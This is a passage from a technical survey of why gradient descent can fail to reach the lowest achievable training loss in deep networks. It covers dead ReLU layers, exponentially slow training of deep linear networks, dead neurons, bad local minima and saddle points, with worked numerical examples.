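The condition covers every c because p, the probability that a parameter starts negative, can be any positive number. For a symmetric start, p is 1/2, and a depth of 100^(n²) is more than enough for the probability of an all-negative layer to tend to one. But if p is 0.01, a layer is all negative with probability 100^(−n(n+1)), so the expected number of such layers at the same depth is about 100^(−n), which goes to zero.

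Both versions still hold with a fixed number of restarts. If the probability that one run fails approaches 1, so does the probability that ten independent runs all fail, although the networks may have to be deeper before this becomes noticeable. Related theorems cover networks that get wider without getting so much deeper, and rely on single dead neurons instead of whole dead layers.

### Activations and connections

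The main theorems of Do and colleagues require an activation function that is non-negative and constant on a half-line, such as all x below zero. The ReLU and the ReLU with an upper limit both qualify. Because the function's outputs are non-negative, negative weights and a negative bias in the next layer produce a negative sum, which falls in the flat region.

A corollary in the same paper replaces "non-negative" with "bounded below", which admits, for example, a function that clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. With this activation, a neuron's incoming values may be negative, and a negative weight turns them positive. But no incoming value is below −1, so the total is limited, and a sufficiently negative bias still puts the neuron in the flat region for every input.

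The theorems don't apply to the leaky ReLU, the GELU, tanh or the sigmoid, because none of these is flat on any half-line. Depth can still be a problem for such activations, as Kogler and colleagues found when their leaky ReLU networks stalled. The theorems only cover gradients that are exactly zero. If the gradient is 10⁻³⁰, in either a leaky ReLU network or a ReLU network without dead layers, they don't determine whether training eventually reaches the infimum.

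The proofs also require fully connected layers without skip connections. In a residual network, the first step of the proofs fails because signals can bypass a dead layer, so a dead layer no longer makes the output constant. Extra depth also doesn't make it more likely that every block is dead. If each of B blocks were independently dead with probability q, all of them would be dead with probability q^B, which shrinks as depth increases.

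### Initial biases and targets

He initialisation usually sets the biases to zero, and neither paper fully covers that case. In the bound of Cheridito and colleagues, p is the lowest probability, across all parameters, of starting negative. A bias set to zero never starts negative, so p is 0 and the bound only guarantees that the probability of failure is at least zero. The corollary of Do and colleagues for activations that are bounded below requires every bias to have a positive probability density, which a constant bias doesn't have.

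This is a limitation of the theorems as stated, and zero biases do not protect ReLU networks from the problem. If all the weights of a layer are negative and its biases are zero, the layer still outputs zero for every input. The difficulty with zero biases is the derivative. When all the biases are strictly negative, every neuron's value before activation is strictly negative too, so a small change in the parameters leaves the output unchanged, and the derivatives exist and equal zero. With a bias of zero, a neuron whose incoming values are all zero sits at the corner of the ReLU, where the function has no derivative. Cheridito and colleagues allow the training procedure to use any number as the derivative there, and some choices would move the bias.

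If the procedure uses a slope of zero at the corner, as is usual, the layer stays dead. Zero biases then make failure more likely than random biases do, because only the n² weights have to be negative. At width 2, the chance of an all-negative layer rises from 1/64 to 1/16. In a network with 1,000 layers, the probability that a start avoids all such layers falls from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻²⁸, so even a million restarts would almost certainly all fail.

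For the ReLU, these proofs depend on the initial values only through p, so rescaling the weights makes no difference here either. If p stays above a fixed positive number, a deep enough network of fixed width fails with probability close to 1.

Both papers also exclude targets whose average is the same for every input, since a constant is then the best predictor. This assumption excludes very little, because learning a constant doesn't require a neural network. *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent* (2021) proves a positive result for ReLU networks in the excluded case, where the target function is constant.

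Whether the assumption holds depends on which distribution it refers to. If labels are pure noise, their average is the same for every input, so no network has a lower true risk than the best constant. But if a finite set of examples has random labels, a large enough network can memorise each input's label, so the infimum of the training loss is below the best constant loss. The bound of Cheridito and colleagues also applies to a distribution that consists only of the training examples. In that case, a dead network fails to fit them at all, which is a failure of optimisation rather than generalisation.

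### Optimisers and step sizes

The argument works for any optimiser that does not change a parameter whose gradient has always been zero. This includes stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, and Adam, which Do and colleagues cover explicitly. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the sum of a small constant and the square root of the second. In a layer that starts dead, both averages are zero, so the step is zero divided by the small constant, which is zero.

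A layer that dies during training might recover, because its running averages still contain earlier gradients and can keep changing its weights for a while after its gradient has become zero. The theorems avoid this complication by counting only layers that are dead from the start, so they leave out some failures, such as those of the networks that died during training in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

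The framework of Cheridito and colleagues does not cover weight decay, because their training loss depends only on the function the network computes, not on the size of its parameters. The result usually still holds with weight decay, because an all-negative layer stays all-negative under decay.

The argument fails when noise is added directly to the parameters, because the noise can revive a dead layer. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* tracks the share of dead networks over time among 512 small ReLU networks under such noise at each of five strengths of weight penalty. It also calculates the share expected in the long run.

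Step sizes make no difference, because any number times zero is zero. They can be constant, shrink over time or follow any other schedule.

*Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves a different negative result about Adam. It shows that, for a learning problem whose optimal risk is above zero, the parameters never converge if the squared step size divided by the batch size does not go to zero. With a constant step size of 0.001 and batches of 64 examples, this ratio stays at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the result applies. Shrinking the steps or enlarging the batches over time can take training outside the conditions of that theorem, but the dead layers in the theorems above stay dead under any schedule of step and batch sizes.

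## Deep linear networks: training that succeeds only after exponentially many steps

Dead layers stop training permanently, but they occur only with activation functions that have a flat part. A deep linear network computes W_L⋯W₂W₁x, a product of weight matrices applied to the input. It has no activation functions, so its neurons can't die. Gradient descent can still get stuck far above the infimum of the loss for a number of steps that grows exponentially with depth before reaching it.

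### Why linear networks isolate the effect of depth

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a linear network with many layers can compute the same functions as one with a single layer, as long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. The infimum of the loss is then the same at every depth. With one layer and a convex loss, the training problem is convex, so any difficulty in training a deeper linear network comes from splitting one matrix into many factors.

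The splitting does not create bad local minima. In *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, Laurent and von Brecht (2017) proved that, for any training data, every local minimum is global if the same width condition holds and the loss is convex and differentiable in the output. Squared error and the usual classification losses meet both requirements on the loss.

If the loss is not differentiable, a linear network can have a local minimum that is not global. One example is a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, p and q, trained on the loss |p| + max(1 − q, 0) − 1. When the first-layer weight is 0 and the second-layer weights to p and q are 1 and 0, the loss is 0. No small change to the weights lowers it, although the lowest possible loss is −1.

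The theorem does not imply that gradient descent reaches a minimum, or limit how long that takes. With three or more layers, the loss is extremely flat where all the weights are small, because the gradient for each matrix is a product that includes all the other matrices. The second derivatives also vanish where all the weights are zero.

### A product of single weights

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied the simplest case, where every layer is a single number. The loss is

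F(w₁, …, w_L) = f(w₁w₂⋯w_L),

and its derivative with respect to w_j is f′(w₁⋯w_L) times the product of all the other weights.

The main theorem makes two assumptions.

- The function f is differentiable, and on every interval from −1/2 up to a finite number it is strictly increasing with bounded slope. Its values at or above −1/2 all exceed its infimum by at least a fixed amount, so training succeeds only if it brings the product below −1/2. One example is (p + 1)², the squared error for an input of 1 and a target of −1. The choice of sign is arbitrary, and the same argument works for positive targets.
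- The initial weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is Glorot and Bengio's rule at width 1. The probability that a weight lies within a of zero is at most a constant times a, and the mean of |w| is below 1. That mean is about 0.80 for normal weights and 0.87 for uniform ones.

Under these assumptions, there are positive constants c, c₁ and c₂, independent of L, such that for any step size up to exp(cL), gradient descent needs at least exp(c₁L) steps to bring the loss within some fixed distance of its infimum. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c₂L), which tends to one as depth grows at width 1. Restarting helps little, because at most about one in exp(c₂L) starts might escape the bound.

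In a 50-layer network with standard normal weights, the mean of log|w| is −(0.577 + 0.693)/2 = −0.635, where 0.577 is Euler's constant and 0.693 is log 2. The logarithm of the product's magnitude is therefore typically near −31.8, so the magnitude is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The product's mean square is exactly 1, but as in the narrow leaky ReLU networks, rare starts with unusually large products account for that mean. Individual starts commonly differ from the typical magnitude by a factor of about 2,600 in either direction.

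The product of 49 weights is typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With the loss (p + 1)², f′ is about 2 near p = 0, so a step of size 0.1 changes a typical weight by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Changing it by 0.01 at that rate takes about 1.6 trillion steps. The weight smallest in magnitude moves fastest, because its derivative is proportional to the product of the other 49 weights, which are all larger. Among 50 normal weights, the smallest is typically about 0.017, and it would need roughly 100 billion steps to reach zero and change the sign of the product.

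### Why the gradient stays small

Shamir proves that the gradient stays tiny throughout a neighbourhood of the starting weights, and that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to leave it. The proof covers a neighbourhood because a gradient that is tiny at the start might grow quickly once the weights move. A fixed bound on how fast the gradient can change would rule this out, but a product of many weights has no such bound over the whole parameter space.

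Suppose that every product of L − 1 of the weights has size at most α, and that every single weight has size at least δ. To raise one of these products from α to β, training must raise the logarithms of the weights' sizes by a total of at least log(β/α). Raising the logarithm of a weight's size by r means increasing the size by at least δr. The weights must then move a combined distance of at least δ·log(β/α), so the parameter vector must move by at least

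δ·log(β/α)/√(L − 1).

With probability close to 1, a random start satisfies this with α = exp(−2CL) and δ = exp(−CL) for some constant C. With β = 2α, the neighbourhood has a radius of about exp(−CL)/√L, and the gradient inside it is at most about √L·exp(−2CL). Even with a step size of exp(CL/2), gradient descent needs on the order of exp(CL/2)/L steps to leave the neighbourhood. Until then, the product of all the weights remains close to zero, so the loss stays a fixed amount above its infimum.

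With the typical values for 50 weights, the neighbourhood has a radius of about 0.0017, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 needs at least about 600 million steps to leave it. This minimum is much lower than the 100 billion steps estimated above because the proof uses a loose bound on the gradient.

### Starts near one, and eventual success

In a residual network, each layer starts close to the identity map. The equivalent for single weights is to start them all near 1, which keeps the product and the initial gradient at ordinary sizes. Shamir's second theorem shows that the exponential delay remains. If every weight starts within L^(−c) of 1 for some positive c, the initial product lies between two positive constants, and the step size is below a constant, then gradient descent always needs at least exp(c₁L) steps, so the result does not depend on a random draw.

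With the loss ½(p + 1)², the product p of the weights starts near 1 and has to reach −1, so all the weights begin to fall. When 50 weights have fallen to 0.9, their product is about 0.005, and when they have fallen to 0.5, it is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The loss drops quickly from 2 to about 0.5, then hardly changes. If the weights fall nearly together, they take about 6 × 10¹³ steps to reach 0.5 with a step size of 0.1.

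Training does get through this phase in the end. Shamir's third theorem gives an upper bound for the loss ½(p − y)² with a fixed negative target y. Gradient descent brings the loss below any ε > 0 within

exp(Õ(L)) · max(1, log(1/ε))

steps, where Õ hides factors that are logarithmic in L. Up to those factors in the exponent, this matches the lower bounds.

The upper bound requires a step size that shrinks like a power of 1/L, initial weights below a fixed size, and an initial product above y. It also requires the sizes of any two weights to differ by at least some power of 1/L, and every product of all but two weights to stay below a constant. Uniform random weights meet these conditions with high probability, but normally distributed weights do not quite meet the fixed size limit, because the largest slowly grows with L.

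Training can finish because the weights differ. If their product has the wrong sign, the weights shrink in magnitude and the gaps between them widen, so the smallest weight reaches zero well before the others. It then changes sign, after which every weight grows in magnitude until the product reaches the target.

### Matrices instead of single weights

Shamir tested whether the delay also occurs with 25-by-25 matrices. The loss was ½‖W₁W₂⋯W_L − Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the target Y was minus the identity matrix. The loss is 12.5 when the product of the weight matrices is zero, and Shamir counted a run as converged when its loss fell below 0.1. Shamir ran gradient descent 50 times with each of three initialisations at every depth from 2 to 8, using a step size of 0.001 and a limit of a billion steps.

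| Start for each matrix | Variance of the random entries | Steps needed as depth grew |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries only | 1/25 | Exponential growth |
| Identity plus random entries | 1/(25L) | No exponential growth |
| Identity plus smaller random entries | 1/(25L)² | Exponential growth |

Exponential growth is therefore possible with matrices too, and which initialization avoids it depends on the size of the random entries. But eight layers is a short range for judging a growth rate, and the result concerns one target chosen to be difficult. Shamir also tried other objectives and concluded that exponential delays are "not particularly common" in wider networks.

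One possible explanation is that a single number must pass through zero to change sign, whereas a matrix can change into almost any other without passing through the zero matrix. A product that starts near the identity must still pass through a matrix that sends some direction to zero, because its determinant starts positive and the target's is −1 (the dimension, 25, is odd). The other 24 directions can keep ordinary sizes when this happens.

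Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, found a similar sensitivity to the scale of the initial weights on real data. They trained linear networks with hidden layers of width 32 to predict ethanol concentrations from 128 sensor features, and tuned the step size separately for each scale. A three-layer network converged within a few hundred steps over a range of scales. An eight-layer network converged in a reasonable time only within a narrow band of scales, and outside that band training did not finish within a million steps. Doubling every weight multiplies the output of the three-layer network by 8 and that of the eight-layer network by 256, so the initial scale must be chosen much more precisely for the deeper network.

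### Networks narrower than they are deep

*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) extends Shamir's lower bound from layers with a single weight to layers with weight matrices. The loss is ½‖aW_L⋯W₁X − Y‖², where the columns of X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and a is a constant that keeps the mean squared output from growing exponentially with depth. Some linear map fits the targets exactly, so the infimum is 0. The initial weights are independent normal variables, with enough variance in each layer that no single layer shrinks signals by more than a power of L.

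Suppose that no layer, including the input and output, is wider than a constant times L^(1−γ), for some 0 < γ ≤ 1. Then, for sufficiently large L and any step size up to exp(cL^γ), the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for at least exp(c′L^γ) steps, with probability at least 0.9. A network that outputs zero has a loss of 0.5‖Y‖², which is also the lowest loss that any constant output can achieve if the targets have mean zero.

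If the width stays fixed as depth grows, γ is 1 and the delay is exponential in L. If the width is about √L, the delay is exponential in √L. In both cases the exponent is proportional to the ratio of depth to width, which also determines how much a signal typically shrinks at initialization.

The theorem gives a failure probability of 0.9 at every large depth, so it does not establish that this probability tends to one as depth grows. The 0.9 comes from a step in the proof that bounds how much any stretch of layers can magnify a signal. That step allows other constants, so 0.9 is not a measured rate, and the theorem does not imply that a tenth of starting points train quickly.

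The proof follows Shamir's plan. Any stretch of at least a tenth of the layers shrinks every vector exponentially. The gradient for one layer contains the product of the layers before it and the product of those after it, and at least one of these products covers such a stretch. Hu and colleagues show that the long products stay exponentially small after any sufficiently small change to the weights, so training needs exponentially many steps to leave the region around its starting point.

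They also trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. The data were 16 random inputs with 1,024 entries each, and a random linear map generated 10 target values for each input. Heat maps of the loss after 1,258 and 10,000 steps, relative to its starting value, show a sharp boundary between networks that trained and those that did not. With independent normal initial weights, the boundary is a line along which width is proportional to depth. With orthogonal initialisation, the boundary is at about the same width for every depth, which agrees with a positive theorem in the same paper.

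The size of the initial signal is consistent with this boundary. In a linear network, each layer of width n typically shrinks a signal's length by a factor of about exp(−1/(2n)). Over 700 layers, the signal falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size at width 10, but only to 0.03 at width 100. The experiments also go beyond the theorem, which limits the input dimension as well as the hidden widths. However, "untrainable" in the heat maps only means untrained after 10,000 steps.

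Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already proved that gradient descent converges quickly from normally distributed initial weights when width exceeds a multiple of depth, so the lower bound of Hu and colleagues cannot extend to much wider networks.

Even wide networks can train slowly if their initial weights are too small. If the hidden layers are about as wide as the input and the weights have variance s²/n, where n is the width, each layer multiplies a typical signal's length by about s. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) show in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* that, for small s and L ≥ 3 layers, the time to escape from the region around zero is proportional to s^(−(L−2)). With two layers, it is proportional only to log(1/s). For s = 0.1, s^(−(L−2)) is 10 at three layers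 and 100 million at ten.

After the escape, depth can speed up training. Watanabe and colleagues found that if the target depends strongly on directions in which the inputs vary little, the loss falls as a power law in time that is steeper for deeper networks. For easier targets, the exponent does not depend on depth. They measure time from the escape, so the speed-up does not include the wait beforehand.

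### Starts from which training never succeeds

Gradient descent on a deep linear network fails permanently from some starting points. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (Bartlett, Helmbold and Long, 2018) gives an example in which every layer starts at exactly the identity matrix and the target matrix Φ is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ. The inputs have uncorrelated entries of variance 1, so the loss is ½‖W_L⋯W₁ − Φ‖².

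1. All the layers are equal at the start and receive equal updates, so they stay equal.
2. Each layer keeps the eigenvectors of Φ, and its eigenvalues change independently of one another. The eigenvalue a that belongs to −λ changes to a − h·a^(L−1)(a^L + λ) at each step, where h is the step size.
3. The whole network multiplies that eigenvector by a^L. If L is even, a^L cannot be negative, so the loss is at least λ²/2 at every step.

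The infimum is 0, since one layer could equal Φ while the others remained at the identity. The loss therefore always stays a fixed margin above the infimum during training, whatever the step sizes. A penalty that pulls each layer towards the identity does not help. If L is odd, a large step could change the sign of a, so the theorem applies only to a version of the algorithm that keeps every layer within a distance of 1 from the identity.

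The obstacle is the symmetry of the starting point. In two dimensions, a half-turn multiplies every vector by −1. A 100-layer network can produce it by rotating 1.8 degrees in each layer, which keeps every layer close to the identity. But gradient descent from the identity keeps each layer's matrix symmetric, and the matrix of a small rotation is not symmetric. Training produces no rotation because the starting point does not favour clockwise or anticlockwise.

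*Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the same obstruction in networks whose weight matrices are all diagonal. If every diagonal entry starts at the same positive number, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero) cannot produce an output map with negative entries. Taking the difference of two such networks removes the restriction.

A linear network with one weight per layer can also fail permanently after a random start. Orthogonal initialisation sets each of its weights to 1 or −1. Shamir notes that if the initial product of the weights has the opposite sign to the target, gradient descent with small steps may never converge. All the weights then shrink towards zero at the same rate and none crosses it, so the product keeps the wrong sign. With independent random signs, half of all starts have this problem. Shamir's theorems exclude this distribution because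 |w| has a mean of exactly 1 and does not vary.

### Never, or not within any affordable time

Bartlett and colleagues point out that training depends continuously on the initial weights. If gradient descent never succeeds from the exact identity, it must be very slow from a starting point sufficiently close to it. This may explain why, in Shamir's matrix experiments, training was slow from the near-identity starting point with the smaller random entries.

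Training time can be calculated for a network of four weights with product p and loss ½(p + 1)², where three weights start at 1 and the fourth at 1 − d. For very small steps, the difference between the squares of any two weights stays constant, so training takes a time of about 1/d, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. This is about 100 for d = 0.01 and about a million for d = 10⁻⁶, and training never finishes for d = 0. With 50 weights, the time grows like d⁻²⁴, so halving d makes training about 17 million times longer.

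A continuous random distribution produces an exact tie with probability zero, so these width-1 networks usually face an exponential delay and fail permanently only in exceptional cases.

In practice, the number of steps one can run matters more than what happens in the limit. Each extra layer with a normally distributed weight multiplies the typical gradient by about 0.53, which nearly doubles the training time. Running a thousand times as many steps therefore allows only about 11 more layers.

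Which remedies can work depends on whether the failure is permanent. Rescaling the gradient cannot revive a dead layer, but it can help a slow linear network, where the gradient points in a useful direction but is too small. Shamir lists adaptive step sizes and added noise as possible ways around the lower bounds, which apply to plain gradient descent. *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (2021) finds that in very deep networks the curvature of the loss vanishes along with its gradient, leaving a flat plateau around the starting point. It also finds that adaptive methods can train through this plateau, where plain stochastic gradient descent struggles.

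In the 50-weight example, 32-bit rounding removes every update of plain gradient descent, so training never gets past its slow start. Adam moves the weights faster, but its steps are still small because the constant in its denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, is far larger than a typical gradient of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. With a step size of 0.001, a typical weight moves by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per step. At that rate, a change of 0.01 would take about 1.7 million steps in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.6 trillion for plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

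## Other ways to miss the infimum: partly dead networks, local minima, saddle points and minimisers at infinity

A dead layer keeps the loss a fixed margin above its infimum, and a deep linear network usually takes exponentially long to reach its infimum. A live network can also learn for a while and then settle at a loss slightly or far above the lowest its architecture allows.

### Missing by any amount and missing by a fixed margin

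Let Gₖ be the gap between the lowest loss that training ever reaches on the k-th architecture in a sequence and the infimum for that architecture. A theorem can show that training misses the infimum by any amount, meaning

P(Gₖ > 0) → 1,

or by a fixed margin, meaning that for some ε > 0 that does not depend on k,

P(Gₖ ≥ ε) → 1.

Showing that networks miss the infimum by a fixed margin is a stronger result than showing that they miss it. If the gap is Gₖ = 1/k, every network in the sequence misses its infimum, but the loss gets arbitrarily close to it as the networks grow. Dead layers at constant width give a fixed margin. When single neurons die but the rest of the network stays alive, the proofs establish only a gap of unknown size.

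### First-layer neurons that never switch on

The main theorem about single dead neurons comes from *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025). The theorem's basic version makes these assumptions about a sequence of fully connected ReLU networks with one output.

- The loss is the mean squared error on a set of training examples. The inputs lie in a fixed cube and no two of them coincide, but the targets can be anything.
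- All weights and biases start as independent normal variables with mean zero and the same variance, which may change from one architecture to the next.
- The number of parameters goes to infinity. The width of the first hidden layer limits the widths of the others through some fixed function, which may grow as fast as one likes.
- The probability that the infimum of the training loss is positive tends to one.

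Then the training loss stays above its infimum at every step with probability tending to one. This holds for any step sizes and batch sizes, and a more general version covers Adam and seven other variants of stochastic gradient descent.

The third assumption leaves two ways for a network to grow. If the first hidden layer gets wider without limit, individual dead neurons prevent gradient descent from reaching the infimum. If its width stays bounded, so do the widths of all the other layers, and the network can only grow deeper, so the earlier theorems on dead layers apply.

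For a widening first layer, the proof uses first-layer neurons that are dead from the start. They stay dead because there is no earlier layer to change their inputs. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen show that if at least three first-layer neurons are dead and the infimum is positive, no choice of the other parameters brings the loss down to the infimum.

A network with one hidden layer shows why three neurons make a difference. For a single input x, the function

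max(x − r, 0) − 2·max(x − s, 0) + max(x − t, 0),

with s halfway between r and t, is a triangular bump that is zero outside the interval from r to t. If the interval contains only one training input, adding a multiple of the bump changes the output for that example and no other. Three neurons can therefore remove the whole error on one example. With several inputs, the bump can run along a direction in which no two training inputs line up.

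This argument also gives a minimum size for the gap. If the loss on M examples is m, at least one example has a squared error of m or more, so repairing it lowers the loss by at least m/M. With 1,000 examples, 30 dead neurons allow ten repairs, so the trained loss exceeds the infimum by at least 1 per cent of its own value. Training therefore misses the infimum, but the guaranteed gap is tiny if the trained loss is tiny.

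The number of dead neurons depends on the inputs. For a single input that ranges from 0 to 1, a neuron wx + b is off everywhere if b and w + b are both negative, which has probability 3/8 when w and b are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. The chance of fewer than three dead neurons is 21 per cent at width 10, 0.7 per cent at width 20 and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at width 50. These probabilities fit the general bound, which falls exponentially with the width of the first hidden layer.

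A neuron is very unlikely to be off on the whole input cube when the inputs are high-dimensional. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1, as in MNIST, this happens only if its bias is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of its positive weights. A standard tail bound puts the probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so we would not expect even one such neuron in any network anyone could build. A neuron also gets no gradient if it is off for every training example, which is more likely because real data fill a small part of the cube. But we can still infer very little about image classifiers of ordinary size from the theorem's limit in width.

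The assumption of a positive infimum is restrictive too. A network with one input and a hidden layer of M − 1 ReLU neurons can fit any M points exactly. If the dataset stays fixed while the network widens, the infimum soon becomes zero and the theorem no longer applies, so the number of examples has to grow with the network.

The probability that three first-layer neurons are dead depends only on the first layer, so extra depth does not make this failure more likely, at least in the proof. Depth increases the guaranteed probability of failure only by making it more likely that a whole layer is dead.

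### Why the loss can still become small

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, prove a positive result that at first looks like the opposite. They study gradient flow on the true risk of a network with one input, one hidden layer of width n and one output. The activation clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only the biases and leaves the weights at their random initial values. The target is a strictly increasing function made of polynomial pieces, without noise. For some positive constants c and κ, the expected risk in the limit of infinite training time is at most

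c·n^(−κ).

With probability at least 1 − c·n^(−κ), the risk at every time t is at most c·n^(−κ) plus a random constant divided by t. The theorem does not specify κ.

The initialisation is far from the usual one. All incoming and outgoing weights are positive, with incoming weights of size n^β for β above 2.75 and outgoing weights of size n^(−α) for α between 3/4 and 1. Each neuron is therefore almost a step function, which rises from 0 to 1 over a very short interval and adds a small amount to the output. Training the biases moves these steps along the input axis until their sum follows the increasing target. A second theorem covers the ReLU under stricter conditions, including a target that curves upwards.

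The two theorems describe different networks, but they would be compatible even if they described the same ones. The lowest squared error that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons can reach on a smooth, curved function of one input falls roughly like 1/n⁴. If 3/8 of the neurons are dead, the live ones can do no better than about 1/(5n/8)⁴, which is 6.6 times as large. Training would then miss the infimum by a constant factor at every width, even though the loss would go to zero as the width grew. At n = 100, the two errors would be about 10⁻⁸ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁸, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the function.

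Do, Hannibal and Jentzen likewise conclude from their own theorem that if stochastic gradient descent works in their setting, it must approach a loss strictly above the infimum but close to it. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert saw this pattern in simulations that trained all the parameters of ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers, mostly from standard initialisations. This is some evidence that the good outcome does not depend on their special initialisation, but none of these networks was very deep.

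### Bad local minima

A network can have a local minimum above its lowest achievable loss even when none of its neurons is dead. Petersen and Zech suggest a single ReLU neuron as an example. Suppose the network v·max(wx, 0) has two training examples, input 1 with target 1 and input −1 with target 2, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. If w is positive, the network can fit only the first example, and its lowest loss is 4. Every point with w positive and vw = 1 is therefore a local minimum with a loss of 4. If w is negative, the network can fit only the second example, and its lowest loss is 1, which is the minimum for this architecture. Any continuous path from positive to negative w passes through w = 0, where the output is zero for every input and the loss is 5.

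Suppose w and v start as small independent normal values and the step size is very small. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of 1 or 4, each with probability 3/8. In the remaining quarter of cases, v starts negative and larger in magnitude than w, which drives w to zero and leaves the loss at 5.

The bad minimum exists at any width. If all n neurons have positive w and together fit the first example, no small change to the parameters reduces the error on the second. But a wider network is much less likely to end there. Each neuron has a 3/8 chance of starting where it can fit a given example, so the chance of leaving at least one example unfitted is about 2·(5/8)ⁿ, or 1.8 per cent for ten neurons and 0.02 per cent for twenty. The existence of bad local minima therefore shows little about training unless one also knows what fraction of starts lead to them.

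*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) proves that the training loss has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. A basin here is a bounded, closed set of parameter settings such that every nearby setting outside the set has a higher loss. It is bad if it contains no global minimum. The theorem holds at any depth and for any continuous activation, but it requires distinct non-zero inputs and a loss that is convex in the network's output.

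In the proof, the outputs of the last hidden layer form a matrix with one column per example. If the columns are linearly independent, the output weights alone can fit every example, and because the loss is convex in those weights, a strictly descending path leads to the infimum. With enough neurons and a suitable smooth activation, an arbitrarily small change to the earlier weights makes the columns independent. A limiting argument extends the absence of bad basins to other continuous activations.

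In the two-example network, this means that at width 2 or more, a path leads out of the bad minimum without the loss ever rising. One neuron can produce the whole output on the first example while another's outgoing weight v falls to zero. The second neuron's w can then move from positive to negative without changing the loss, after which raising its v lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not take this path because its first part is flat. Stochastic gradient descent does not take it either, because both examples have zero gradient at the bad minimum.

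A function without bad basins can still trap gradient descent from a large share of starting points. Li and colleagues give the example (1 − uv²)², which is zero at (1, 1) but has a local minimum with value 1 at every point where v = 0 and u is negative. These points form an unbounded line, so they are not a basin. Gradient flow keeps u² − v²/2 constant, so it ends on this line if it starts with u negative and |v| below √2·|u|. If the starting u and v are independent normal variables with equal variance, this happens 30 per cent of the time.

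Li and colleagues show that bad basins can exist in narrower networks. For any distinct non-zero inputs and any width below the number of examples, some choice of targets and activation gives a one-hidden-layer network with a bad basin. For many smooth activations, a single neuron and three examples are enough. However, ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases have no strict basins, whatever their width. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so no set of equally good weight settings is bounded. This gives little reassurance, because the bad minima in the single-neuron example are impossible to leave without going uphill.

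These constructions use targets chosen to produce a basin, and they do not show how many random starts fall into it. They also use only one hidden layer, so they do not show whether adding layers makes bad minima more common. At any depth, deep linear networks have no bad minima under the conditions given earlier, and a wide enough last layer rules out bad basins. For narrow nonlinear networks, the effect of depth is unknown.

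Petersen and Zech give a different reason to expect that points with zero gradient and a high loss are mostly saddles. They write the matrix of second derivatives of the mean squared error as H₀ + H₁. H₀ has no negative eigenvalues and does not depend on the targets, while H₁ is proportional to the size of the errors. If H₁ has a negative eigenvalue, large enough errors make H₁ outweigh H₀, and the loss then curves downwards in some direction. They prove the decomposition for one hidden layer, but the rest is a plausibility argument.

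This fails for dead networks, which can be at flat local minima with a high loss. When a dead network outputs the best constant, its second derivatives are the same for every example and the errors sum to zero, so H₁ is zero however large the individual errors are.

### Saddle points that flatten with depth

The function (w₁w₂ + 1)² has its minimum of 0 wherever w₁w₂ = −1. If both weights start at 1, they stay equal, like the layers in Bartlett and colleagues' example. With small steps, they shrink towards the saddle at (0, 0), and the loss falls from 4 towards 1 but never goes below 1.

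Gradient descent escapes the saddle from almost any other starting point. Near the saddle, the sum of the weights shrinks at each step by the same proportion as their difference grows. With a step size of 0.01 and weights that start at 1 and 1 − 10⁻⁶, the difference becomes large after about 700 steps. If the initial difference is 10⁻¹², this takes about 1,400 steps. The delay is rarely a serious problem because it is proportional to the logarithm of the initial difference.

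This escape is slower with more than two layers. For the loss (w₁w₂⋯w_L + 1)², all derivatives of orders 1 to L − 1 are zero when every weight is zero. With two layers, the second derivatives there give one direction of downward curvature, and a small displacement along it grows exponentially. Deeper networks have no such direction because their second derivatives are zero at that point. If every weight has size 0.1, the derivative for each is about 0.2 with two layers and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with ten. When the starting weights differ by 10⁻⁶, escape takes about 50 million steps of size 0.01 with four weights, by the earlier calculation, compared with 700 with two.

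Depth therefore makes this saddle much worse as an obstacle, but mainly by lengthening the wait, since permanent failure still needs an exact tie.

Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, train deep linear classifiers from normally distributed initial weights whose standard deviation goes to zero. The network stays near the saddle for a long time, and the loss barely changes. The accuracy can still change because it depends only on which output is largest. It rises quickly, falls, and recovers much later, when the loss starts to drop. For one synthetic task, they prove that the accuracy tends to 100 per cent, then falls to 0, and later returns to 100 per cent and stays there.

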